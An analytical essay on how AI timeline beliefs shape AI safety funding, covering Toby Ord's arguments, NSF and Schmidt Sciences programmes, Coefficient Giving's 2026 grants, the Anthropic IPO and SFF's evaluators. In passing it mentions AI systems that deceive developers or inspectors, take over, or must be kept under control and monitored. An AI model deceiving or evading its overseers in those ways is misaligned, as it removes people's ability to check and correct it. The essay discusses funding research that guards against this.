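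Another commenter criticised Ord more harshly and wanted him to narrow his uncertainty at least as much as Eli Lifland had. But by this commenter's own account, Lifland's median forecast for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was then 2035 or 2036, only a few years before Ord's date for transformative AI.

Lifland has since moved his forecast much earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) nearly doubles its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Such quick changes support Ord's view that nobody should be very confident. But both changes were towards earlier dates, which is some reason to put less weight on the late end of a broad distribution than Ord does.

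### What a five-year wait costs

After *The Precipice* came out, Ord assumed there was no time for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. It only has to be more than 1.25 times as valuable, before that discount, to beat a project that takes effect immediately.

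The loss could be as high as 50%, according to the interview, in which case the slow project would need twice the impact of the alternative. Ord argues that this loss is easily worth accepting if the slow project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would still be their best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. This is because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

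Ord separately considers neglect. He expects AI safety to be more neglected now than later, and says this sometimes matters more than the chance of being late. The two effects can be combined. Suppose, in rough agreement with his distribution, that AI has a 10% chance of arriving in two years, 10% in four, 30% in eight and 50% in twenty. If crowding divides the value of a unit of work by 1.2 for every year until AI arrives, the two earliest dates account for 59% of the value of a project that pays off immediately. A project that takes five years to pay off would miss both dates and keep only 41% of that value, so it would have to be about 2.4 times as good to match the immediate one.

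Shorter timelines make the loss larger. Before accounting for crowding, a book begun in early 2026 would have kept a little under half its value under Kokotajlo's distribution from that time, which had its median in 2030. Under his group's November forecast, it would keep much less.

A factor of 2.4 fits within "several times better", so Ord's guess may still hold, though he offers no data on how people's options compare. His guess also concerns individuals choosing their own work. Ord's best option may be much better than his second best because few other people could write his books. A funder choosing among dozens of applications is more likely to find several of similar value near the cut-off, where a 2.4-fold penalty would change many decisions.

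Some LessWrong readers questioned the deadline. Ord's signs of transformative AI include AI that could take over the world, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. One commenter found it plausible that AI would become able to take over only years after doing the other two. Another replied that AI capable of putting half of humanity out of work would also be doing AI research, perhaps a hundred times faster than people. Ten years' worth of ideas would then take about five weeks, and vastly superhuman AI would soon follow. A researcher who finishes her training after AI has transformed the job market could still help to prevent a takeover if the first commenter is right, but would have almost no time to do so if the second is.

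### Specialising within a shared portfolio

Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against early arrival, and he considers governments' neglect of short timelines a bigger mistake than his colleagues' overconfidence in them. He worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is working on.

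He compares a minister for AI to someone responsible for a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, while others expect ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan, because there may be no time for anything else. But if it makes no other preparations and the volcano stays quiet, it will have wasted years it could have spent building earthworks to divert the lava.

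In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (August 2026), Ord proposes that people specialise within a shared portfolio. He says that people who can achieve something now should carry on, while those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to rise to influence over a decade, shouldn't abandon it because AI might arrive first. The safety community should then make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period. In a conversation with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours likewise argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage.

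Ord suspects that fear of regret leads people to avoid slow projects. They worry about feeling like a "chump" if AI suddenly makes years of their work obsolete, even if the choice was right given what they knew. Cotton-Barratt blamed a similar fear for the neglect of scenarios in which AI arrives early. People can regret planning for either short or long timelines, so fear of regret is a poor guide to which grant is better.

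Two foundations with identical timelines could divide the work, with one paying for inspection procedures and the other for doctorates. An outsider might wrongly conclude that they disagreed about when AI will arrive. Small donors can specialise more easily because they can fund work suited to some arrival dates and leave the rest to others. Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's money that it has to fund work for most of the possible dates itself.

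Someone also has to track who is covering what. One commenter on the Forethought essay wanted the main groups to agree on a strategy, with rough estimates from several respected sources and a diverse set of projects, and to present it in a form the general public could use. The commenter who preferred Lifland's estimate doubted that timelines matter much. This commenter argued that, whatever the date, people need some influence over the most reckless companies and over politicians, and can get it only by winning politicians over and helping them into higher office.

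### Will general researchers turn to catastrophic risk?

The calculations so far count all the work that a field-building grant produces as safety work. Some of the work a broad grant funds will probably have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the value of the grant falls in proportion. The table uses the original worked example, without compounding, to show how much of the work has to be relevant before each funder prefers field-building to the targeted grant.

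| Assumptions | S | L |
|---|---|---|
| No crowding, 3-year lag | 39% | 19% |
| Crowding of 1.2 a year, 3-year lag | Prefers the targeted grant even at 100% | 52% |
| Crowding of 1.2 a year, 1-year lag | 80% | 38% |
| Crowding of 1.2 a year that stops after ten years, 3-year lag | 78% | 25% |

With steady crowding and a three-year lag, even L needs about half of the work to be relevant. Long timelines alone are therefore a weak reason to fund a general academic programme if most of its researchers will never work on the problem.

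Researchers who start in other areas could still switch to safety work once the danger becomes obvious, if they have enough time to retrain. Ord expects that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible to people who now have only arguments for it. He also warns that a sudden jump, with five years of progress in one year, could skip the smaller failures that would have prompted a response. A general workforce would therefore be much more useful if progress is gradual.

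### What the National Science Foundation paid for

Coefficient Giving has tried this kind of grant. In February 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it joined the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in a programme on "learning-enabled systems" (systems that use machine learning). It recommended a $5 million grant to the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), lists Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, as another partner. HigherGov's copy of the notice, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gives the total funding as $20 million.

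NSF wanted foundational research on systems whose safety could be ensured "with high levels of confidence". The systems should withstand extreme events, and people should be able to monitor them for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. According to the notice on HigherGov, applicants also had to specify clear, precise safety guarantees for the whole system and support any claim to have met them with rigorous evidence from mathematical proof, experiments or both.

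These aims could apply to an AI system that might escape human control, but they apply at least as well to a delivery robot. The standard of evidence is easier to meet for the robot, because an engineer can write down a rule that it must never come within a metre of a person and then try to prove that it won't. Nobody has a comparable formula for the requirement that a language model never deceive its developers.

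Later in 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million of awards. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that the money went to eleven projects, an average of about $1 million each. They included work on safety-aware learning algorithms and two projects on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. One of these two used distributional methods, which predict the whole range of possible rewards, not only the average, and so can help a system avoid rare disasters. The other was a framework in which a system with perception learns to follow a written specification.

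Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes "Bridging offline design and online adaptation in safe learning-enabled systems", a project by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory. From these short descriptions, all four projects appear to be about making learning systems dependable, and none is specifically about AI that deceives people or resists correction.

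On one reading, money for academic AI safety drifts towards ordinary reliability research because many engineers already do it. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* describes the programme as an attempt to give software developers the safety culture that civil engineers already have. That would be valuable, but some of the worst AI scenarios involve systems that try to mislead their inspectors, which bridges never do.

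A more generous reading is that the programme maintains a pool of researchers with skills useful for safety work. Safety researchers may well need to estimate an upper limit on the chance of a rare disaster, or to detect when a system is behaving unusually. Academics who have spent three years on such problems would need less retraining than those who have only worked on making models more accurate.

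The programme may also have influenced NSF, which spent over $800 million on AI in the 2023 fiscal year, according to GovCIO Media. That is forty times the programme's total budget, so a small change in how NSF spends the rest of its AI budget could matter more than the eleven projects.

Sharing the cost with NSF also means that fewer of the projects have to be relevant for the grant to be worthwhile to Open Philanthropy. If its $5 million was a quarter of the $20 million, it paid about $250,000 towards each million-dollar project. The grant was then at least as good as paying the full cost of only relevant projects, as long as at least a quarter of the programme's projects bore on catastrophic risk. This assumes that NSF would otherwise have spent its share on irrelevant work.

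A funder could test the two readings by comparing what the eleven teams have published since their awards with the work of applicants who narrowly missed out. The programme can't keep the teams working on the subject for long, because its last deadline for proposals was in January 2024 and NSF has since archived it.

### What Schmidt Sciences asks for

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asks academics for work much closer to catastrophic risk. Its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, likens developing the most advanced AI to alchemy, because researchers have no scientific understanding of what makes these systems trustworthy.

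Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, a notice for its researchers, lists the programme's three aims: to characterise and forecast misalignment in frontier systems, to develop measurements and interventions that generalise, and to find ways to oversee AI with superhuman capabilities while addressing risks from multiple AI systems interacting. Schmidt Sciences wrote in its LessWrong post of the call that the misalignment work should include studying why models still learn goals that fail in new conditions, despite current safety measures.

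Schmidt Sciences offers grants of up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million, for one to three years. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a separate pilot programme that offers $300,000 to $1 million for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

Academic grants therefore don't have to be slow or remote from catastrophic risk. A three-year project that started in autumn 2026 would finish in 2029, before the doctoral students in the opening example published their first papers. The call also names the dangers it covers, so it relies less on researchers changing subject later.

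Research could still drift away from catastrophic risk. Schmidt Sciences welcomes proposals outside the agenda's questions if they clearly advance the same scientific objectives, and the programme aims to enable "trustworthy deployment" as well as control risks. An academic who studies why chatbots give inconsistent answers could plausibly present that as work on general measurements. How far the programme stays focused on catastrophic risk will depend on which proposals its reviewers prefer. Applicants were due to hear decisions in summer 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

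### Trainees who do something else

Some people who receive safety training may go on to advance AI capabilities. Suppose 60% of the researchers a grant trains work on catastrophic risk, 20% advance capabilities and the rest do neither. If each capabilities researcher undoes the work of one safety researcher, the net benefit is the same as if only 40% had worked on safety. That is below the 52% L needed in the case with steady crowding and a three-year lag, so L would switch to the targeted grant.

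How much of this harm a funder causes depends on what the trainees would have done otherwise. A student who was going to work on AI capabilities anyway does no extra harm by taking a safety fellowship first. The research topic also matters, because work that makes reinforcement learning more reliable could help companies deploy it sooner.

Ord's views on moral norms suggest a partial safeguard. Many AI models now reason in ordinary language before they answer, so researchers can read much of their thinking. In the interview, he warns that research that made this reasoning illegible in exchange for a meaningful gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever done. He hopes researchers will come to see such work as deeply wrong, and notes that nobody has to patrol laboratories to stop human cloning because most scientists don't want to do it. Students learn many of these norms from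 their supervisors, so a funder worried about capabilities should care about who supervises the fellows as well as what they study.

Even graduates who stay in AI safety may find that priorities have changed. The slow projects Ord considers worthwhile include international treaties, alternatives to current alignment methods and institutions for a world with little work left for humans. Each needs people with different training, and students who start in 2027 will have to choose their subjects years before anyone knows which is most urgent. A funder could let fellows change topic halfway through, or pay for two years at a time and renew the grant if the work still seems useful. But good students might turn down a doctorate with only two years of guaranteed funding, and those who accepted would have a reason to choose projects they could finish in that time.

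## What Coefficient Giving changed as its timelines shortened

Coefficient Giving is a useful test case because it has the largest budget in the field and its staff now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to. If their choice of grants depends on when they expect it to arrive, they should have moved money from slow, broad grants to fast, targeted ones.

Coefficient Giving has described the change in its timelines only loosely. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) stated that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI "within a decade". In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The head also reported that their own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue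 growth of AI companies and daily use of the products. Neither statement includes a probability, so outsiders can't tell how far the organisation's median estimate moved.

### Claire Zabel's two teams

Claire Zabel's career seems to fit the common explanation. From 2018 to 2024 she ran the capacity-building team, which funds field-building. In 2025 she launched AI Short Timelines Special Projects. According to her staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, she now leads this team, which finds and starts initiatives she thinks would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon.

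It is hard to tell what the team funds, because Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a list of the team's grants. A special project for short timelines could equally be an inspection procedure or a crash course for engineers. Two more of the organisation's staff pages, *Max Daniel* and *Moritz von Knebel*, cover a senior programme officer who used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a chief of staff who joined in May 2026.

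Field-building also continued after Zabel stopped working on it. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records that the capacity-building team gave about $1 million to ARENA, the machine-learning bootcamp, in January 2025. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, published under the organisation's new name, Coefficient Giving, invites further applications.

The subject of this field-building has narrowed, though. The team used to have a single call for outreach projects, dating from 2021. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* explains that two calls replaced it, one for transformative AI and one for everything else, including effective altruism. A funder who becomes more worried about AI can make this change without giving up field-building.

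The other AI teams each cover a theme, such as policy or technical research, and Coefficient Giving says these teams hedge across timelines. Its head of AI grantmaking also thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI comes late. Funders tend to speak well of their own portfolios, but if this is right, the case for most of these grants doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Timelines could still affect which grants staff make first when they don't have time to make them all.

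### Closing an open call for proposals

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser explained that his colleagues at Coefficient Giving had put more effort into creating organisations themselves as timelines shortened. Staff attribute this change to timelines more directly than any other. They look for an important gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new project start quickly. They closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this work.

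The call for AI governance projects is probably what Coefficient Giving changed as its timelines shortened. Open Philanthropy had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely but warned that it might have to stop if short of staff. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gives a deadline of 25 January 2026. The call accepted both research projects and training programmes, so closing it took money away from both targeted work and field-building.

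Muehlhauser instead wanted to create organisations with narrower subjects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer, technology for verifying agreements and more specialised outside auditors. Although these subjects are targeted, a new auditor still has to hire people, win the trust of the companies it audits and learn the job, so its first useful audit could easily be two years away.

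Muehlhauser also gave a reason unrelated to timelines, which was that many of the gaps had attracted no good applications. A funder who expected AI in 2045 would face the same problem, but would have time to publish the call again the next year.

### Grants that are both targeted and field-building

Several of the organisation's largest commitments in 2026 support work on a narrow subject at a growing institution. The lags in the table are rough estimates based on what each grant pays for, because no recipient has promised results by a specific date.

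| Grant | Amount | Subject | Does it enlarge the field? | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions | Aligning superintelligence | Yes, if it hires from outside | About a year |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million to start | Mathematics for AI safety | Yes | One to two years |
| Project Tailwind | $200,000 to over $200 million each | Any catastrophic risk from AI | Yes | One to four years |
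| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Keeping untrustworthy AI under control | Somewhat | Months |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Public data on AI progress | Somewhat | Months |

Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, was a month old when it announced its $160 million grant in July (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). The grant is nearly as large as the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in all of 2024.

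*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research. Resolution believes that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years and that AI has only recently become good enough to make real progress on the theory. Success could bring either greater confidence that a system is aligned or evidence of why alignment is hard.

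This work addresses a named risk, and short timelines are the stated reason for the hurry. But Resolution is building a permanent research institution with a portfolio of topics, rather than running a defined project that ends in a year or two. Part of its budget will go to outside researchers and to infrastructure that the whole community shares.

Resolution enlarges the field only when it hires people new to safety research, such as theorists from mathematics departments, rather than staff from other safety nonprofits. It pays much more than nonprofits and universities usually do. Coefficient Giving made the last $52 million conditional on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs, which gives it some protection if the right people are hard to find.

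The mathematicians' institute is more clearly field-building. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, is setting it up to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, he hopes to hire 10 to 30 of them by January and have 30 to 100 for September 2027. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, so a hundred more would be a sizeable addition.

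At the prices in the opening example, $10 million would pay for twenty students to finish doctorates by 2032. Tsimerman could have more researchers than that within a year, because universities have already trained them for a decade or so. If they need a year to learn the subject, their first useful results might come in 2028. But the initial grant is only $100,000 for each of a hundred mathematicians, so his larger plan will need more money.

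In September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and argues that AI needs institutions of its own. The project's team is sending out talent scouts and paying a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant for founders: $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months, and more for an exceptional team. Applications must address catastrophic risk from AI, and an automatic filter removes any that don't.

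The lag varies widely. A founder who starts quickly can apply for the second grant after three months. One who is funded at the end of 2026 and plans for the full 18 months would launch in mid-2028, by which time the team in the opening example would have finished its inspection procedure. A funder certain that AI will arrive in 2028 would fund the first founder but not the second.

Redwood Research and Epoch AI already have teams, so they can use larger budgets to produce more work almost immediately. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity over three years. Its data on AI progress would be useful whether AI arrives in 2029 or 2040, and is not specific to any one catastrophic risk. However, Coefficient Giving chose to publicise these grants, and they may be more ambitious than the rest of its portfolio.

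### Shorter waits for a decision

Coefficient Giving has also shortened the part of the payoff lag it controls directly. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution waited six weeks. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it.

Faster decisions help targeted grants more than field-building grants, since Funder S lost more from a year's delay on the targeted grant in the worked example. A funder that used to take a year to decide and now takes a month might therefore start to favour targeted projects even if its AI timelines stayed the same.

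### The money it expects from AI shares

Coefficient Giving says it is growing so fast partly because it expects a wave of new donations, mainly from people who own shares in AI companies, and wants organisations to be ready for it.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has projected that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The figure covers giving to all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

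The argument for preparing now is that organisations grow slowly. If a good organisation can double its budget every year without wasting money, one that starts with $5 million in 2026 could use $20 million in 2028, when the new donors arrive. If it were founded in 2028 instead, it could use only $5 million that year, however much they offered.

Policy organisations may have especially little room for more funding. In *The Flood*, Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington, most of them using similar tactics. He expects new donors either to overfund these groups and provoke a backlash or to hold their money back. He wants donors to fund a wider range of groups first, a form of field-building that would need to happen within about a year.

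Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, raising $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would come to nearly $120 billion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* adds that the company has pledged 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at the same valuation.

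Very little of this is cash yet. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold just over 23 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, those shares come to about $1.9 billion. Employees usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell. OpenAI may not list until 2027 or later, so only half of Berger's condition has been met. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

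80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might also take years to reach projects because there are so few grantmakers. If employees can sell in mid-2027, donors then need a year to choose grants, and recipients need another year to hire, the first useful work would appear in mid-2029. That would probably be too late if the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right.

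Coefficient Giving has two reasons to spend more now, and they suit different arrival dates for AI. If AI arrives in 2028, the funder should pay for whatever produces useful work before then, and the coming wealth hardly matters. If AI arrives in the 2030s, the best use of its 2026 budget may be founding organisations that can absorb that wealth. Preparing for the wealth is a reason to spend more now only if several years remain.

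### Small donors who give first

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if billions of dollars are on their way, a small donor's money may achieve more before they arrive. He said he would probably time his own donations accordingly.

Global health shows how a large increase in money can lower the bar for grants. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a July gift to GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities. The post also notes that both organisations lowered their funding thresholds in 2026. Coefficient Giving halved its own, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark, so it will now consider grants half as good as the weakest it would have accepted before.

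A lower bar also makes it more likely that a large funder would have paid for a small donor's project a year later. If so, the gift only brings the work forward by a year. The case for giving early is therefore strongest for donors who have short timelines and choose projects that can start at once.

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work in August alone, so the easiest opportunities may also be gone already. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that large donors already fund most of the obvious opportunities. He suggests that small donors look at political candidates and partisan groups, some of which can't accept institutional money.

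### A crash could cut funding as timelines lengthen

The value of the founders' pledges depends on the price of AI shares, which has been unstable. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but after a market fall on 5 November some were considering $1.1 trillion. The pledges come to about 8% of the company, so their implied value fell from $160 billion to $88 billion in roughly a month. The shares then rose 17% on their first day of trading.

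Shares often do badly after a large listing. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the largest IPOs ever, in which more than half the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. Anthropic's donors could face a fall like this before most of them have made a single grant.

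Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude had estimated 10%, and said they would have guessed higher. This is one person's answer plus an estimate from a model made by one of those companies, so it shows only that some people in the field take the possibility seriously.

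A crash would probably coincide with slower progress in AI. Investors might sell because models had stopped improving, or companies might stop building data centres because they could no longer borrow. Timelines would then lengthen just as donors had less to give. This would especially hurt field-building, which is most valuable when AI arrives late. If a donor planned to pay for the ten doctoral students in the opening example by selling $5 million of AI shares over five years, an 80% fall at the start would leave enough for two.

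Someone who replied to Chen wondered whether this would matter much, since funding might be worth far less if AI had slowed down. The danger would be less urgent, but there would also be less money and fewer researchers, so each remaining dollar could do more. If a crash shrank the field, a funder who still had money might find slow projects unusually good value.

*Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) describes effective altruism as still recovering from the collapse of FTX. To reduce the risk of charities losing another fortune, a donor can sell some AI shares early and set aside the full cost of any fellowship before offering it.

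Coefficient Giving's present budget looks safer than the expected wave of donations, although Chen suspects that its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is heavily exposed to AI. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated that Moskovitz's fortune and the foundation he shares with his wife, Cari Tuna, totaled about $21 billion, excluding some other charitable funds. The couple's Anthropic stake was then worth about $500 million, a little over 2% of the total. It is worth more now, and their other investments may also fall if AI companies lose value. Still, a crash would hurt them less than it would hurt donors whose whole fortune is in Anthropic shares.

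### Would the budget have grown anyway?

Expected donations and shorter timelines both gave Coefficient Giving a reason to spend more in 2026, so the growth of its AI budget can't show which mattered. Its giving outside AI offers a rough comparison.

| Area | Before | In 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $351 million in 2025 | Over $1 billion expected | At least 2.8 times |
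| Biosecurity | $65 million in 2025 | Over $150 million by September | At least 2.3 times |
| Global health, through GiveWell | $175 million, as first planned for 2026 | $1 billion gift in July | At least 5.7 times |

The gift to GiveWell grew by a larger factor than the AI budget, though AI timelines are not an obvious reason to buy more malaria nets. The gift may have been a one-off, and the comparison is between two plans for the same year. Biosecurity is a weaker comparison because some of its funders worry that AI will help people make weapons. But the whole organisation was clearly expanding, and Coefficient Giving attributes its growth in global health and animal welfare to the money it expects.

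Hiring explains some of the rise too. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before it changed its name that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending for a year or two. He had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. A funder with those two problems would hire more staff and start more organisations whatever its timelines.

The yearly totals don't show whether money moved from field-building to targeted work, because they combine the two. If field-building received 40% of the $168 million in 2024 ($67 million) and 15% of $1 billion in 2026 ($150 million), its share would have fallen by more than half while its budget more than doubled. Someone looking only at shares would conclude that short timelines had turned the organisation against field-building, even though more money was available for work such as training programmes.

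Coefficient Giving's grants suggest that it now cares more about speed, but not that it has given up on enlarging the field. It closed an open call, created a team focused on short AI timelines and cut its approval times. It also paid to bring up to a hundred mathematicians into AI safety, choosing people who had already finished their doctorates. If its timelines had lengthened while its budget grew just as fast, a return to grants that take five years or more to produce results would have been the clearest sign that its funding choices depend on timelines.

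## Whether timeline beliefs explain why funders disagree

Coefficient Giving's timelines and budget changed at about the same time, so its record can't show which of them changed its grants, but a comparison between funders might. If timelines explain why funders disagree, those who expect transformative AI sooner should make grants that produce results sooner, and those with similar timelines should mostly agree on what to fund.

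The prediction about lags would be wrong if funders with short timelines paid for doctorates as often as other funders. Even if it were right, it would be weak evidence that timeline beliefs explain the disagreement if all the funders with long timelines were science agencies, which would fund universities anyway.

The prediction about agreement would fail if funders with the same timelines kept choosing different grants and gave other reasons for their choices. Their reasons matter because funders who agree about everything might still divide the work, as Ord recommends. Funders who share an adviser may also make similar grants even if their timelines differ. Luke Muehlhauser mentions in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders.

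Either test requires knowing what each funder believes about timelines. Inferring those beliefs from a funder's grants would assume the link being tested, and the inference could easily be wrong. About 86% of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025 was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026, SFF set aside about 30% of its expected budget for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It says it wants to support kinds of organisation it has rarely funded before, and it argues that people may need human enhancement to keep pace with AI. The 2026 allocation therefore need not mean that SFF now expects AI much later.

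### What funders have said about dates

SFF distributes money mostly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The table compares him and SFF with three funders from earlier sections.

| Funder | Stated timeline | Main instruments | Typical lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | "Quite uncertain" | Pays for SFF's grants | Same as SFF | His reply to a reader, 2025 |
| SFF | None stated | General support for organisations | Six to eight months for a full round, then however long the recipient takes | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
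| Coefficient Giving | Perhaps "a few years", as the view of many experts | New and growing organisations | Months to four years | Its September 2026 statement |
| Schmidt Sciences | None known | Academic research grants | One to three years | Its 2026 call for proposals |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | None known | University research grants | About three years | Its 2023 call for proposals |

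Only Coefficient Giving offers even a rough date, and it attributes that date to other people, so there is too little data to calculate a correlation between timeline beliefs and lags.

The lag column also may not reflect a funder's intentions. Nearly all the 2025 grants that SFF lists are for general support, which recipients can spend on quick or slow projects. A funder's average lag could shorten just because a recipient changed its plans.

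Tallinn's statement is the most useful one in the table. In April 2025, a reader asked him whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his money in light of his timelines. He replied in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had no plan, and that even if he knew for sure that money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". Knowing the date would let him rule out grants that were too slow, but he would still have to choose among the fast ones.

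Some funders may hold a belief about timelines without acting on it. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, argues that effective-altruist grantmakers outside catastrophic risk should do more to prepare for AGI. He makes grants for alternatives to meat and includes himself in the criticism, though he is only about 70% confident that some version of his claim is true. If he is right, knowing such a funder's median date for AGI would reveal little about its grants.

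A little evidence comes from people who lead the field, some of whom advise funders. In February 2026, 59 of them gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI (the median was 2033) and said which risks deserved more resources. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned towards spending less. But people with earlier dates also tended to think catastrophe more likely, which could explain their preference just as well. The questions didn't cover how soon funded work should produce results, so the answers don't show whether people with early dates would reject a doctoral fellowship.

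### One funder, several evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) records allow a closer comparison, because several groups of evaluators allocate one person's money. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names most of the twelve people who evaluated applications in 2025, working in three tracks. Each evaluator estimated how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decided how far to trust each evaluator. Together they recommended $34.33 million.

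The table shows how much four organisations received on the advice of the six evaluators in the Main Track and the three in the Freedom Track.

| Organisation | What it does | Main Track | Freedom Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Pairs junior researchers with mentors | $289,000 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | Runs research fellowships for people from other disciplines | $12,000 | $1,002,000 |
| SecureDNA | Screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 |
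| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Works to prevent the development of unsafe superintelligence | $46,000 | $1,561,000 |

Even if the evaluators had different timelines, that would hardly explain the first two rows. MATS and PIBBSS both train researchers in programmes that last months, so an evaluator who thought there was no time for training should have marked both down, but each track gave far more to one than to the other.

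The differences exaggerate how much the evaluators disagreed. In this process, evaluators take turns giving money to whichever organisation they value most at that point. If the Freedom Track pays for most of what PIBBSS needs, the Main Track has less reason to add to it. MIRI is an especially poor guide to their disagreement because two of the Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run it and presumably didn't recommend money for it.

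Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the three Freedom Track evaluators, gave low priority to developing talent and to other work that only supports the field. He explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that he could see plenty of good direct work to fund and expected other evaluators to favour training. Neither reason depends on when AI arrives. He acknowledged, as a counterargument, that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon have a lot of money to give away, so it might be worth enlarging the pool of people who could use it.

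Mowshowitz also likes to fund "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason. Such theory can easily take many years to produce anything a company could use. Yet a year later he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is a short timeline by most standards. If he already held similar views in 2025, he is a counterexample to the prediction about lags. He might answer that faster methods won't work on superintelligence, so their speed is no advantage.

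### What the law allows

Congress created NSF to support science, and most of its research money goes to universities. Even if everyone at NSF believed transformative AI would arrive in 2028, the agency would still have to spend nearly all its budget on ordinary science. Its grants are therefore almost no evidence of when its staff expect transformative AI.

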